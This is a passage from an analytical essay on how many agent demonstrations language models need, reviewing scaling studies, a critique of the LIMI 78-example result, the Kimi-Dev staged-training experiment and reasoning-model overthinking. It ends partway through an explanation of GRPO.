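Song and colleagues also trained on increasing amounts of their data. They report that the score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, from 6.2% with none to 57.8% with 60,000, and began to level off after 48,000. This does not necessarily show that imitating more demonstrations keeps helping until a developer has nearly 50,000.

The paper's 60,000 "samples" almost certainly include repeats, with a trajectory counted each time the model trained on it. The filtered set has 12,567 trajectories, and the researchers trained for five passes, which makes 62,835, close to the 60,000 they cite. The samples can't all be different successful trajectories, because the teachers succeeded only 52,845 times, even before filtering.

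The leveling off at 48,000 then came after about four passes over the full set, or after five passes over some 10,000 trajectories, depending on how the team built the smaller sets. Either way, the model had nearly used up a pool of about 12,600 demonstrations. A larger pool could still have helped, as the extra 300,000 trajectories did in SWE-HERO. The whole training run was also short when measured in weight updates, with only about 245 at a batch size of 256.

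As the number of samples grew, the trained agent's average run also shortened from about 115 turns to 94, and its written reasoning fell from 14,800 tokens to 12,700. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learned more direct ways of working and wasted fewer steps on loops.

### Curves from within one study

Ludwig and colleagues varied only the amount of training data for their 14-billion-parameter model, which gives a cleaner answer than comparing results across teams. Trained on trajectories without code execution, the model scored 42.1% with data from 4,000 pull requests and 49.1% with data from 150,000. That is a gain of 7 points from 37 times as much data, or about 1.3 points per doubling, and the score rose fastest below 32,000 pull requests.

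Ludwig and colleagues give no score for the untrained 14B model, but the first 4,000 pull requests appear to account for most of its gain even if it started with a high score. If it started at 16.4%, the score SWE-Gym's own 14B agent reached after training, the first 4,000 would account for 79% of the gain. If it started at 6%, like the larger model in its family, they would account for 84%.

A flat curve on one benchmark can understate the value of more training data. The 300,000 trajectories without execution added 6.5 points to the 32B model on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are all in Python. On SWE-bench Multilingual they added 13.3 points, from 30.8% to 44.1%, even though the training data was also all Python.

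The teacher's ability also limits how much additional demonstrations can help. In the same evaluation, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified, so the student trained on its runs was already within about 7 points of it. A student can outperform its teacher, for instance if filtering removes the teacher's mistakes, but imitation doesn't directly train it to do so.

Outside coding, the first thousand demonstrations appear to help less. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, describes WorkForge, a set of 16,665 office tasks in 40 professional fields. Each task comes with a folder of real documents, 42 files on average, and requires a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Each trajectory has about 32 steps and 76,000 tokens. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, one of the strongest models in the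 ASAP tests, on up to 16,000 trajectories.

| Training trajectories | Agents' Last Exam | WildClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 21.5 |
| 16,000 | 28.7 | 29.9 |

Agents' Last Exam and WildClawBench both consist of long tasks and give partial credit. The first thousand trajectories account for roughly a quarter of the total gain on each. After that, each doubling of the data adds 3.3 points on Agents' Last Exam and 2.1 on WildClawBench, and scores at two intermediate sizes also fit the upward trend. More data kept helping up to the largest size tested.

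The difference from coding may come from the variety of the work. Fixing most bugs involves the same few steps: finding the code, reproducing the fault, editing and testing. WorkForge spans 40 fields and 60 file types, and an agent that has learned to reconcile invoices may know little about grading exams. In Donoway and colleagues' toy model, adding parts to a skill stretches the curve in this way. Agents' Last Exam is also a harder test, on which even the strongest commercial models in the comparison scored only 48.3.

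The study also shows how much depends on earlier training. The researchers gave the same 16,000 trajectories to Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba had already post-trained. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it gained 3 points, while the base model gained 28. On Agents' Last Exam, it gained 1.2 points, from 32.7 to 33.9. The base model reached 28.7 after training on all 16,000, below the 27B model's starting score. The two models differ in architecture, so this isn't a clean test, but 16,000 demonstrations clearly didn't replace all of Alibaba's post-training.

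### Loss falls before the agent works

Benchmarks are expensive to run, and small models' scores are nearly all close to zero. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning of Code Agents*, Han (2026) instead measured loss on the agent's part of trajectories the model hadn't seen. Han used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on random samples from a pool of 67,074 coding trajectories.

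The loss was 0.910 before training, 0.474 after 500 trajectories, 0.414 after 1,000 and 0.387 after 2,000. The first 500 therefore brought 83% of the improvement seen at 2,000. The outputs suggest that the model was picking up the teacher's style rather than that training was eliciting an existing ability. The untrained model answered a bug report with a formatted essay. After 500 trajectories it opened as an agent would, with a sentence about first understanding the problem, and after 1,000 its style was almost identical to the teacher's.

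Han let each model write 300 tokens. At 1,000 trajectories, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a structured edit or shell command, compared with 33–36% at 2,000. He attributes the earlier lack of actions to the 300-token limit, which the opening remarks used up, and he may be right. Even so, 95% of the total improvement in loss came before this change in behavior appeared. Most tokens in a trajectory are easy to predict once a model knows what trajectories usually look like, but a few difficult choices determine whether the bug gets fixed.

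Small datasets therefore tend to look better when judged by loss curves than by the number of tasks solved. Training on SWE-Gym's few hundred trajectories produced about a quarter of the 32B model's eventual gain in solved tasks, although part of the later gains came from better teachers.

### Choosing better demonstrations

To test whether choosing better trajectories reduces the number needed, Han scored every successful one for efficiency and style, mostly on how often the agent repeated an action that had just failed, and then trained on the best. With 500 trajectories, the best-scored set had a loss less than 1% lower than a random set, while doubling the number of random trajectories lowered the loss by 12.6%. With 2,000, the best-scored set's advantage grew to 3.6%, and Han suggests that quality may matter more as datasets grow.

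His other measurements weaken this result. The 3.6% was measured on test trajectories in the top tenth by the same quality score, so the training and test sets were similar by construction. On randomly chosen test trajectories, the model trained on the random set had a loss of 0.3939, and the model trained on the best-scored set had a loss of 0.3943. On low-scoring test trajectories, the model trained on the best-scored set did worse. That model learned to predict the style of its training data, which isn't evidence that it became a better agent.

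Han's study also doesn't support the usual practice of keeping only successful runs. At 500 trajectories, training only on successes did slightly worse than training on a random mixture of successes and failures, though the difference was well within chance. Ludwig and colleagues kept failed runs in their set of 13,200 because they thought it was too small to cut, and still reached 55.7%. Failed runs may still be useful because one can contain fifty sensible steps and a single wrong fix.

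Other kinds of selection measurably affect how many tasks the model solves. Song and colleagues kept only the tasks that the teachers solved on some attempts but not others. The model trained on them scored 57.8%, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of correct trajectories. Tasks that the teachers never solved had no correct trajectories to remove, so the filter removed only tasks that they always solved, which are so easy that a demonstration adds nothing.

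Grading had a larger effect in the WorkForge experiments. A program can check exact facts in a finished document, such as totals and file names, and a language model can judge the content. The researchers built three training sets of 1,000 trajectories each from the same pool of tasks. Selecting by the program's score gave 14.9 on Agents' Last Exam, selecting by the language model's score gave 15.6, and selecting by the average of the two gave 22.1. The 1,000 trajectories selected by the average produced about 60% of the gain that 16,000 produced in the main experiment. However, the share of tasks fully solved rose only from 4.8% to 11.4%, and this single comparison would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

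Training on long trajectories also helps more than training on short ones. The WorkForge model scored 13.3 on Agents' Last Exam and 22.8 on WildClawBench when trained on 1,000 trajectories of at most 20 turns, and 17.5 and 27.8 when trained on 1,000 trajectories of 41 to 60 turns. The second version made twice as many productive tool calls per task on WildClawBench. But each long trajectory contains at least twice as many turns, so only a comparison at an equal number of tokens could show whether long trajectories are better training data or just provide more of it.

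Wang and colleagues instead tried to get more out of the tasks they already had. After they trained Qwen2.5-72B as an agent on Kimi K2 trajectories, they had it attempt the SWE-Gym tasks itself. Three rounds of training on its own successful runs, which come mainly from tasks it could already do, raised its score only from 43.0% to 44.0%.

They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, read a failed attempt alongside the correct fix and write a two- or three-sentence hint about what the agent had missed. The agent tried again with the hint, and they added its successful retries to the training data. This brought Qwen2.5-72B to 51.2% on new tasks without hints, using no additional issues and no stronger agent to copy. GLM-4.5-Air rose from 35.2% to 42.0%, compared with 38.0% when trained on its unaided successes.

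The hints seem to have mostly made the agent more reliable. Compared with training on its own successes, they raised Qwen's pass@1 by 7.2 points but its pass@5 by only 3.0, from 67.2% to 70.2%. The agent could already solve most of these tasks on some attempts. Wang and colleagues reported the best of three checkpoints for each method, which may inflate all the scores a little but shouldn't favor the hint method.

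### Variety and the number of tasks

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) is the most systematic study of how much demonstrations help. A language model wrote 64 imitation apps for shopping, messaging, finance and similar purposes, with 10,472 functions that an agent can call, and 458,752 tasks for these apps. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, solved each task once, and the researchers trained 849 models of four sizes on different subsets of these demonstrations.

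The teacher wrote only 721 million of the full dataset's 5.9 billion tokens. The rest are mostly masked tool output. An average trajectory has about 12,900 tokens, of which about 1,600 are demonstration.

Szot and colleagues could control four things separately: the number of apps $A$, the number of task instructions per app $T$, the number of different databases for each instruction $S$, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database $D$. A shopping task might keep the instruction "buy a red mug" but change the products and addresses in the store, or bury the mug among many other items. The number of training tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$. For each model size they fitted the formula

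$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big) \cdot \sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the predicted score on a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is the best score any of the trained models reached. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the experiments determine the constants $c_0$, $c_A$, $b_0$, $b_T$ and $\nu$. The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the variety of apps and data. The second factor is the fraction of that ceiling the model reaches, which depends on the number of tasks in each app. Adding tasks in the same few apps moves the second factor towards 1, after which the predicted score stops improving.

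Fitted without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, the formula predicted those runs with an average error of 0.0285. A formula based only on the total number of tasks had an error of 0.1706, six times as large, although it had only one fewer constant. Counting tokens instead of tasks did not fix this.

Some of that difference arises because the researchers deliberately varied the composition of their datasets widely, so a formula that ignores composition was bound to do poorly. A plain count would do better among datasets of similar composition. The researchers also tested the law on only one way of generating data. But published agent datasets do differ a great deal in composition, so the number of trajectories alone is a weak predictor of what a model will learn from them.

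The best composition also changes with the size of the dataset. Models learned most from eight apps when they had 64 to 512 tasks, and from 64 apps when they had about 4,000 or more. The best number of databases per instruction also rose, from one with up to 512 tasks to four with more than 4,096. Someone with only a few hundred demonstrations would therefore do better to concentrate them on a few tools. Performance will then level off at a low level, though, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind won't raise it much.

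Szot and colleagues then compared two datasets of 32,768 tasks each, one with many instructions in 32 apps and one with fewer instructions but 64 apps and more varied data. The last row of the table is for models trained with four passes over all the data. The scores are for the hard part of AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated phone apps.

| Training data | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
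|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 26.4% | 61.5% |
| 32,768 tasks, less varied | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.8% |
| 32,768 tasks, more varied | 45.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| 458,752 tasks, four passes | 66.4% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Variety raised the smallest model's score by 6.6 points and the largest model's by almost nothing. The largest also started so high that the full dataset added only 20 points, compared with 52 for the smallest. On another benchmark, ASTRA-Bench, training on either set of 32,768 tasks slightly lowered the 27B model's score, and only the full dataset raised it, from 80.2% to 82.3%.

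Training on a large dataset can make a model worse. Szot and colleagues also trained the 4B and 9B models on Nemotron-Agentic, a public set of about 335,000 trajectories in which a language model had made up the tools' replies. In five of eight comparisons, the trained models did worse than the same models without this training. They blame the dataset's short, simple tasks, which they say don't prepare an agent for longer ones. Too few demonstrations did harm in some early agent studies, but large numbers of them can also do harm if they don't resemble the tasks the agent will face.

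### The 78-example result

LIMI is the best-known case for very small datasets. It fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 78 trajectories and reported that the model's score on the AgencyBench benchmark rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 trajectories from a public coding dataset gave only 47.8%, and the paper concluded that careful curation beats quantity. If 78 examples could make any strong model a capable agent, withholding agent training would be almost pointless.

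LIMI supports only the narrow conclusion that 78 examples can adjust a model that is already a capable agent. GLM-4.5 had agent trajectories in its mid-training, and before LIMI it could already call tools, recover from errors and finish a job.

The training examples also closely matched the test. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, trying each one until it succeeded. They used a command-line scaffold called SII CLI, and the developers ran AgencyBench in the same scaffold. AgencyBench has ten tasks from the same two areas, such as building a chat program or comparing language models on a dataset. Each task has several stages, but with so few tasks, a better approach to two or three of them can change the total score substantially.

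With thousands of demonstrations, it matters whether the model is tested in the scaffold that produced them. The WorkForge researchers trained one model on 8,000 runs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and another on 8,000 runs from a different scaffold, OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On WildClawBench, which ran in OpenClaw, the second scored 6.2 points higher than the first.

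LIMI's developers also tested it on seven outside measures covering customer-service tools, programming, data science and scientific computing. The averages here come from the individual scores on those measures.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | After 78 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench, in SII CLI | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| Seven outside measures, in SII CLI | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| The same seven, without SII CLI | 48.7 | 49.7 |

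The 28-point gain on AgencyBench shrinks to 3.4 points on the outside tests, and to 1.1 when those tests run without SII CLI, the scaffold used in training. The original GLM-4.5 scored more than 6 points higher without SII CLI than with it. The trained model in SII CLI still scored lower than the untrained model outside it. Much of what the 78 examples taught may have been how to work in SII CLI.

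LIMI averages 45.6 on the seven outside measures, but the published average is 57.2. According to a note, the published figure includes AgencyBench, which defeats the purpose of an outside test. Averaging the seven outside measures with the three AgencyBench measures reproduces the published figures for GLM-4.5 (43.0) and five related models, but gives 54.0 for LIMI, not 57.2. The developers also describe LIMI's lead over the model trained on 10,000 trajectories as "53.7 percentage points", but the gap between 73.5 and 47.8 is 25.7 points, or a relative improvement of roughly 53.7%.

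The comparison with larger datasets doesn't show that less data is better. Besides the 10,000 coding trajectories, the developers tried 7,610 web-browsing trajectories and 260 general coding ones, and both lowered GLM-4.5's AgencyBench score, to 36.7% and 29.2%. The smallest of these three sets produced the lowest score, so quantity can't be the explanation. All three were existing public datasets made for other purposes, while the 78 examples were made for this scaffold and this kind of task. Testing whether 78 is enough would require training on, say, 20, 78 and 780 trajectories of the same kind. In WorkForge's experiment of this kind, more data helped at every step.

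LIMI repeated the experiment with GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model from the same family. Its AgencyBench score doubled from 17.0% to 34.3%, so the effect isn't limited to one model. On the seven outside measures, it rose by less than a point. Its 34.3% on AgencyBench is also below the larger model's 45.1% without the 78 examples. Both models had already trained as agents, so these results don't show what 78 demonstrations would do for a strong reasoning model that hadn't.

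## Do stronger reasoning models need fewer demonstrations?

Many people who train agents believe that good reasoning makes training them easier. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), on training small models to use tools, calls strong reasoning essential for agentic tasks, so it adds 4,000 hard search and mathematics problems to its reinforcement learning. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web research, finds that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools, and concludes that agent skill relies on general ability.

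Neither paper measures how many fewer demonstrations a better reasoner needs. The Kimi-Dev study comes closest to measuring this directly. Yang and colleagues trained one model in stages, then counted how many demonstrations the model from each stage needed to become an agent.

### A bug fixer that isn't an agent

The base model Qwen2.5-72B was trained for Agentless, a fixed workflow. A program gives the model a bug report and a list of the project's files, and the model picks which files need to change. The program then pastes those files into a new prompt, and the model writes the edit. The model also serves as a test writer, picking a test file and writing a test that should fail on the buggy code and pass once the bug is fixed.

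In this workflow, the model gives a single answer to each question, and a program can grade that answer immediately. The model never runs a command or reacts to an error message.

The training had three stages:

1. Mid-training on about 150 billion tokens of software data.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while playing the two roles.
3. Reinforcement learning on single-turn answers, with the choice of files already made. The model's answers grew longer during this stage, with more analysis and self-checking.

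Yang and colleagues could therefore compare four versions of one model: the base model, the mid-trained model, the long-reasoning model, and the final model after reinforcement learning.

They shuffled the 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories and made training sets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,016, each containing all the smaller ones. They fine-tuned every version on every set and tested the resulting models as agents on SWE-bench Verified. They also tested each version with no demonstrations and after a single weight update.

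### 100 trajectories against 5,016

With 100 trajectories, the final model matched the best single-attempt score that the raw base model reached with all 5,016. Yang and colleagues count this as $2^{23}$ training tokens against $1.5 \times 2^{28}$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 1.5 \times 2^{5} = 48$$

Yang and colleagues' counts of successful runs imply a score of 38.5% for the raw base model. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a later study of mid-training for coding agents, reported 38.0% after training the same base model on the same data. With all 5,016 trajectories, the final model scored 48.6%, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of late 2024.

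The token counts work out to about 84,000 per trajectory, but the training cut trajectories off at 64,000 tokens, so the counts must include padding or repeated passes over the data. *daVinci-Dev* reports only 110 million tokens in the whole SWE-smith set, about a quarter of Yang and colleagues' figure. This uncertainty barely affects the ratio, which is 48 in tokens and 50 in trajectories.

The estimated saving does depend on the shape of the base model's learning curve. A score of 38% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. Learning curves tend to flatten as data grows, and on a flat stretch a 2-point difference can correspond to thousands of trajectories. If the raw base model was already within 2 points of its best score after 2,000 trajectories, the saving could just as well be 20-fold, which would still be large.

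Most of the final model's advantage over the raw base model seems to come from mid-training. With no demonstrations or a single update, the mid-trained model did worse than the two later versions, but it caught up by 200 trajectories. Since the final model matched the raw base model's best score after 100 trajectories, the mid-trained model probably did so by 200. That would be about 25 times fewer than the raw base model needed, without either of the later training stages. *daVinci-Dev* estimates from Yang and colleagues' chart that the mid-trained model scored about 46% with the full set of demonstrations. On that estimate, mid-training accounts for about 8 of the roughly 10 points between the raw base model and the final one.

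The ordering of the four versions did not always hold. Before any demonstrations, the long-reasoning model was a better agent than the final model. Yang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had fitted the final model too closely to Agentless's questions and answers. If so, the final model already had the skill but couldn't use it in an unfamiliar format until it had trained on a few demonstrations.

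The long-reasoning model also got significantly worse when trained on 200 trajectories, then recovered with more. This is the experiment's closest parallel to the harm that very small datasets did to the early Llama agents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model memorized a narrow style from the 200 examples. But the other versions trained on the same 200, and the paper reports no such drop for them, so one unlucky training run is at least as plausible an explanation.

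### Better first fixes and slightly better recovery

Yang and colleagues also hypothesized that a model that learns to check itself during a long chain of thought will keep making progress during a long agent run. To test this, they limited the number of turns each agent could take and measured pass@3. After training on all 5,016 trajectories, the agent built on the raw base model gained little beyond about 50 turns. The mid-trained model gained little beyond about 60 and the long-reasoning model beyond about 70, while the final model was still improving after 70.

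They also looked at what each agent had achieved by the time it finished its first edit, before it reran its test script. To find this point in each attempt, they had a language model, Kimi K2, label the turns. The counts cover 1,500 attempts across three runs of the benchmark.

| Agent built on | Solved at the first edit | Added by the end of the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | 484 | 94 | 578 |
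| Final model | 605 | 113 | 718 |

The final model's agent solved 140 more attempts than the raw base model's agent. Correct first edits accounted for 121 of these (86%), and this is the skill the model had practiced in single-turn training. The final model's agent also recovered more often, ending with a working fix after a failed first edit about 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the base model's agent. The hypothesis about long reasoning and long runs therefore explains at most a small part of the gain.

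An example from Yang and colleagues shows an agent recovering well from a wrong edit. In sympy, `Symbol` objects had gained an attribute they shouldn't have, because a parent class lacked a declaration. In the fixed workflow, the model never picked the right file in 40 attempts. As agents, all four versions wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, made a wrong first edit, and learned from the script that the bug was still there. Three then tried one wrong file after another. The final model instead wrote a second script to check every parent class, found the one without the declaration, and fixed it.

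### Reasoning ability or practice at fixing bugs?

The Kimi-Dev experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, so it doesn't show that strong reasoners need only 100 demonstrations. The extra training was all about repairing software, which was also the test task. Training on millions of bug fixes teaches a model where bugs tend to be and what fixes look like, whether or not it reasons well.

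The extra training also included agent data. The mid-training mixture contained about 20 billion tokens of synthetic data, which the model was trained on four times, so they made up more than half of the 150 billion tokens. Half of the synthetic data was chains of thought about which files to change, and the other half was simulated agent runs. For these runs, a language model explored real projects with tools for opening and searching files, and the researchers then rewrote the human developers' commits as a series of reasoned edits. They also inserted self-corrections, in which the agent opens a wrong file and then notes that it doesn't need changing.

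These runs used made-up tools and never executed any code, so they were less realistic than the SWE-smith trajectories. But the model was trained on about 40 billion tokens of them, counting repeats, which is roughly a hundred times the size of the largest demonstration set in the experiment. Only the raw base model was trained on the demonstrations without first being trained on these runs.

*daVinci-Dev* allows a further check. It mid-trained the same Qwen2.5-72B on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, with no synthetic chains of thought. Each pull request followed the order in which a developer would work, with the issue first, then the relevant files, then the edits. *daVinci-Dev* then fine-tuned the model separately on SWE-smith's trajectories and on a better set of 18,500 successful runs by GLM-4.6 on real issues. It also fine-tuned Kimi-Dev's final model on the better set.

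| Starting model (72B) | After 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories | After 18,500 GLM-4.6 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev, mid-trained only | about 46% | weights not public |
| Kimi-Dev, all three stages | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| *daVinci-Dev*, mid-trained on pull requests | 46.4% | 58.2% |

On the SWE-smith data, mid-training on pull requests helped as much as Kimi-Dev's mid-training, while using less than half the tokens and no long reasoning. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from knowledge of software repair.

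The right-hand column is more useful for predicting how good an agent a model can become. With more and better demonstrations, Kimi-Dev's advantage over the raw base model disappeared. *daVinci-Dev*'s advantage shrank from 8.4 points to 1.6, and in a 32-billion-parameter version from 4.7 to 1.1. Models trained from both starting points may have come close to the limit of what a model can learn from GLM-4.6's runs. The preparation in Kimi-Dev greatly reduced the number of demonstrations the model needed, but it didn't raise the score that the model could reach with a large, good set.

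The mid-training used 150 billion tokens and replaced about 0.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, by Yang and colleagues' count.

On two other coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench-Live (which uses recent issues), the long-reasoning and final models were also well ahead of the raw base model when demonstrations were scarce, but the gap narrowed as the training sets grew.

### What a clean experiment would need

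To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need a base model whose pretraining contained no agent trajectories, which is hard to find among recent releases. They would train one copy on long reasoning about mathematics and science problems, without tools or software repair. A second copy would train on the same number of tokens of text about software repair, without long chains of thought, and a control copy would train on ordinary text. All the copies would then train on the same nested sets of trajectories, in several random orders, to show whether a dip like the one at 200 was chance or a real effect. The tests would include tasks outside software.

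*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how far reasoning skills transfer, trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems and another by imitation on 40,000 worked solutions. The paper describes the transfer of such training beyond its own domain as actively debated. These two models and their shared base would be good starting points for a trajectory sweep.

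Yandex also has a suitable pair of models, from before and after a late training stage on reasoning examples, but it released only the later one, so outsiders can't run the comparison. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, this stage raised the share of AIME 2026 problems the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts from 33% to 97%, and its pass@8 on Codeforces programming problems from 23% to 69%. Its developers still had to add tool interactions to make it a good agent, which suggests that general reasoning is not most of what an agent needs.

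So far, the only well-supported claim is that intensive practice at the separate parts of a job can cut the number of demonstrations needed of the whole job by a factor of perhaps 20 to 50. It is unknown whether a model that is merely good at mathematics would see a similar reduction, and Yandex's results are mildly discouraging.

### 100,000 demonstrations for models that can barely program

The opposite extreme is a model with almost no relevant knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on ordinary web text, which includes code.

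The old-text model was trained on books, newspapers and patents from before digital computers existed. A few later documents must have slipped in, because the model knows some things about the Second World War, but it still programs very poorly. Researchers gave vintage models like this one some example Python functions and 100 tries at each new problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, while web-trained models did far better.

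A developer with the username ricdomolm then fine-tuned both 13B models on 100,000 SWE-smith trajectories and published them as *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*. The evaluation used 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a minimal scaffold called mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Tasks solved in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-1931 text | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

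The pre-1931 model fixes about 20 real Python bugs per run, though it learned nearly all its programming from agent demonstrations and can't have memorized the original fixes from the web. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to fix bugs, but it takes a great many of them. Kimi-Dev's final model reached about 38% with a thousandth as many trajectories.

The small gap between the twins could be chance, because their averages differ by fewer than six tasks while the web model's own runs differ by eight. We therefore can't conclude from these numbers that web pretraining hardly matters once a model has enough demonstrations.

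Both models also score so close to zero that a real difference in skill would barely show. Suppose that fixing a bug takes four steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability. It would solve 0.8% of tasks at 30% per step, 4% at 45%, and 32% at 75%. Raising per-step accuracy by half therefore adds only about 3 points at the bottom of the scale, but many more further up.

The web twin is itself a weak model. If it was trained on about as much text as the pre-1931 model, 260 billion tokens, then Yandex's base model had 67 times as much general pretraining, at 17.5 trillion tokens. Small models with modern pretraining do far better after the same kind of fine-tuning. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) trained two small Qwen3 models on 400,000 trajectories that a larger Qwen model had produced on SWE-smith tasks, also in mini-swe-agent. The smaller one has 1.7 billion parameters, an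 eighth as many as the web twin, and scored 18.6%, more than three times the web twin's score.

It also had four times as many demonstrations, but *SWE-Lego* suggests that their number isn't the main reason. In that project, Qwen3-8B reached 42.2% after training on 18,000 trajectories. It scored at least seven times as high as the talkie models with less than a fifth as many trajectories. The projects differ in scaffold and data quality, so the exact ratio means little, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

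Olmedo's larger model is informative about elicitation and teaching, because he measured it over 100 attempts per task.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 4.0% | 25.1% |
| The same model after 400,000 trajectories | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 33.2% | 67.4% |

After training, the 4B model solved more tasks in one attempt than it had in a hundred attempts before training, and its pass@100 more than doubled. Neither result would be expected if training had only elicited abilities the model already had.

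Some of the untrained model's failures probably came from trouble with the scaffold's format, which can hide ability, as the JSON test of base models showed. But to explain much of the rise, format trouble would have to make nearly all of a hundred attempts at a task fail, so the demonstrations very likely taught the model something new. The student also closed about 78% of the gap to its teacher, which leaves it little room to improve by imitating the same teacher further.

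These results support the general idea that a better starting model needs fewer demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that stronger reasoning reduces the number needed, because Kimi-Dev, mini-coder and the talkie models differ in size, pretraining, teacher and scaffold all at once, and the largest differences are in their knowledge of code.

### When long reasoning gets in the way of acting

Reasoning training could also make a model a worse agent. A model trained to solve problems by reasoning alone may guess what a file contains instead of opening it.

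Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this in 3,908 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They describe three patterns: an agent keeps writing plans but does little; it issues a string of dependent commands at once without waiting for any results; or it gives up or declares success based on a predicted outcome it hasn't checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked.

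Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks, and reasoning models averaged 3.5 compared with 2.2 for the others. (The paper's text calls this nearly three times as high, but those averages give a ratio of 1.6.)

The correlation doesn't show that overthinking causes failure. An agent that is stuck has more to think about, and a weak model will both get stuck and ramble. Several comparisons in the same paper also count against a simple story in which reasoning training makes agents worse:

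- DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same for overthinking as its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.
- The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31.
- OpenAI's o1 overthought slightly more at low reasoning effort than at high effort, and solved fewer tasks, 21.0% compared with 29.1%.
- The worst scores came from small models. Three versions of Qwen with 7 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, averaged 6.7, but ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes already averaged 5.0.

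In the most telling result, o1 solved 47.7% of the tasks when Cuadron and colleagues let it call tools through its built-in function-calling format, up from 29.1% when it wrote commands as plain text. Its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. The weights may well have been the same in both cases, and nobody taught the model to reason less. Much of what looked like a preference for thinking over acting was apparently difficulty with an unfamiliar way to act.

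There is better evidence that reasoning models underuse optional tools. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a model that could call a tool or answer directly called one in about 27% of its attempts at the start of reinforcement learning. The share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout training because the standard algorithm does nothing to make the model try tools more often. The problem is milder in a coding scaffold, where an agent must take at least one action to fix a file.

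Prompting can correct some of this. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude models shifted from thinking towards acting when the prompt set a target, such as at least 50 tool calls. For other models, a general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better, and no single wording worked for every model.

Reasoning also helps capable agents between actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning and visible actions into categories such as planning, interpreting results and recovering from errors. When reasoning was switched on, most of the interpretation of tool results moved from the agents' visible replies into their chain of thought. At higher effort settings, agents spread the extra reasoning over several kinds of work, in proportions that varied a lot from task to task.

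A model doesn't have to learn long reasoning before agent training. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only briefly on tool use and instruction following, with no long chains of thought, before starting reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a code tool. The model learned to reason and use the tool at the same time, and reached 80.6% on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. However, mathematics with a calculator-like tool is very different from a hundred-step software task.

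## What can a short run of reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning requires only tasks that a program can grade and a model that sometimes succeeds at them, whereas demonstrations require a teacher that can already do the job. Published training runs are often short, at 80 to 200 steps, but each step can involve hundreds of complete task attempts.

### How group-based training works

Most recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for mathematics in 2024, or a variant of it. For each task, a training step goes like this:

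1. The current model attempts the task several times, usually eight or ten, each time in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. A program grades attempt $i$ and gives it a reward $R_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The trainer computes the attempt's advantage $\hat{A}_i$, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group.
4. The trainer changes the weights so that the tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

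The advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

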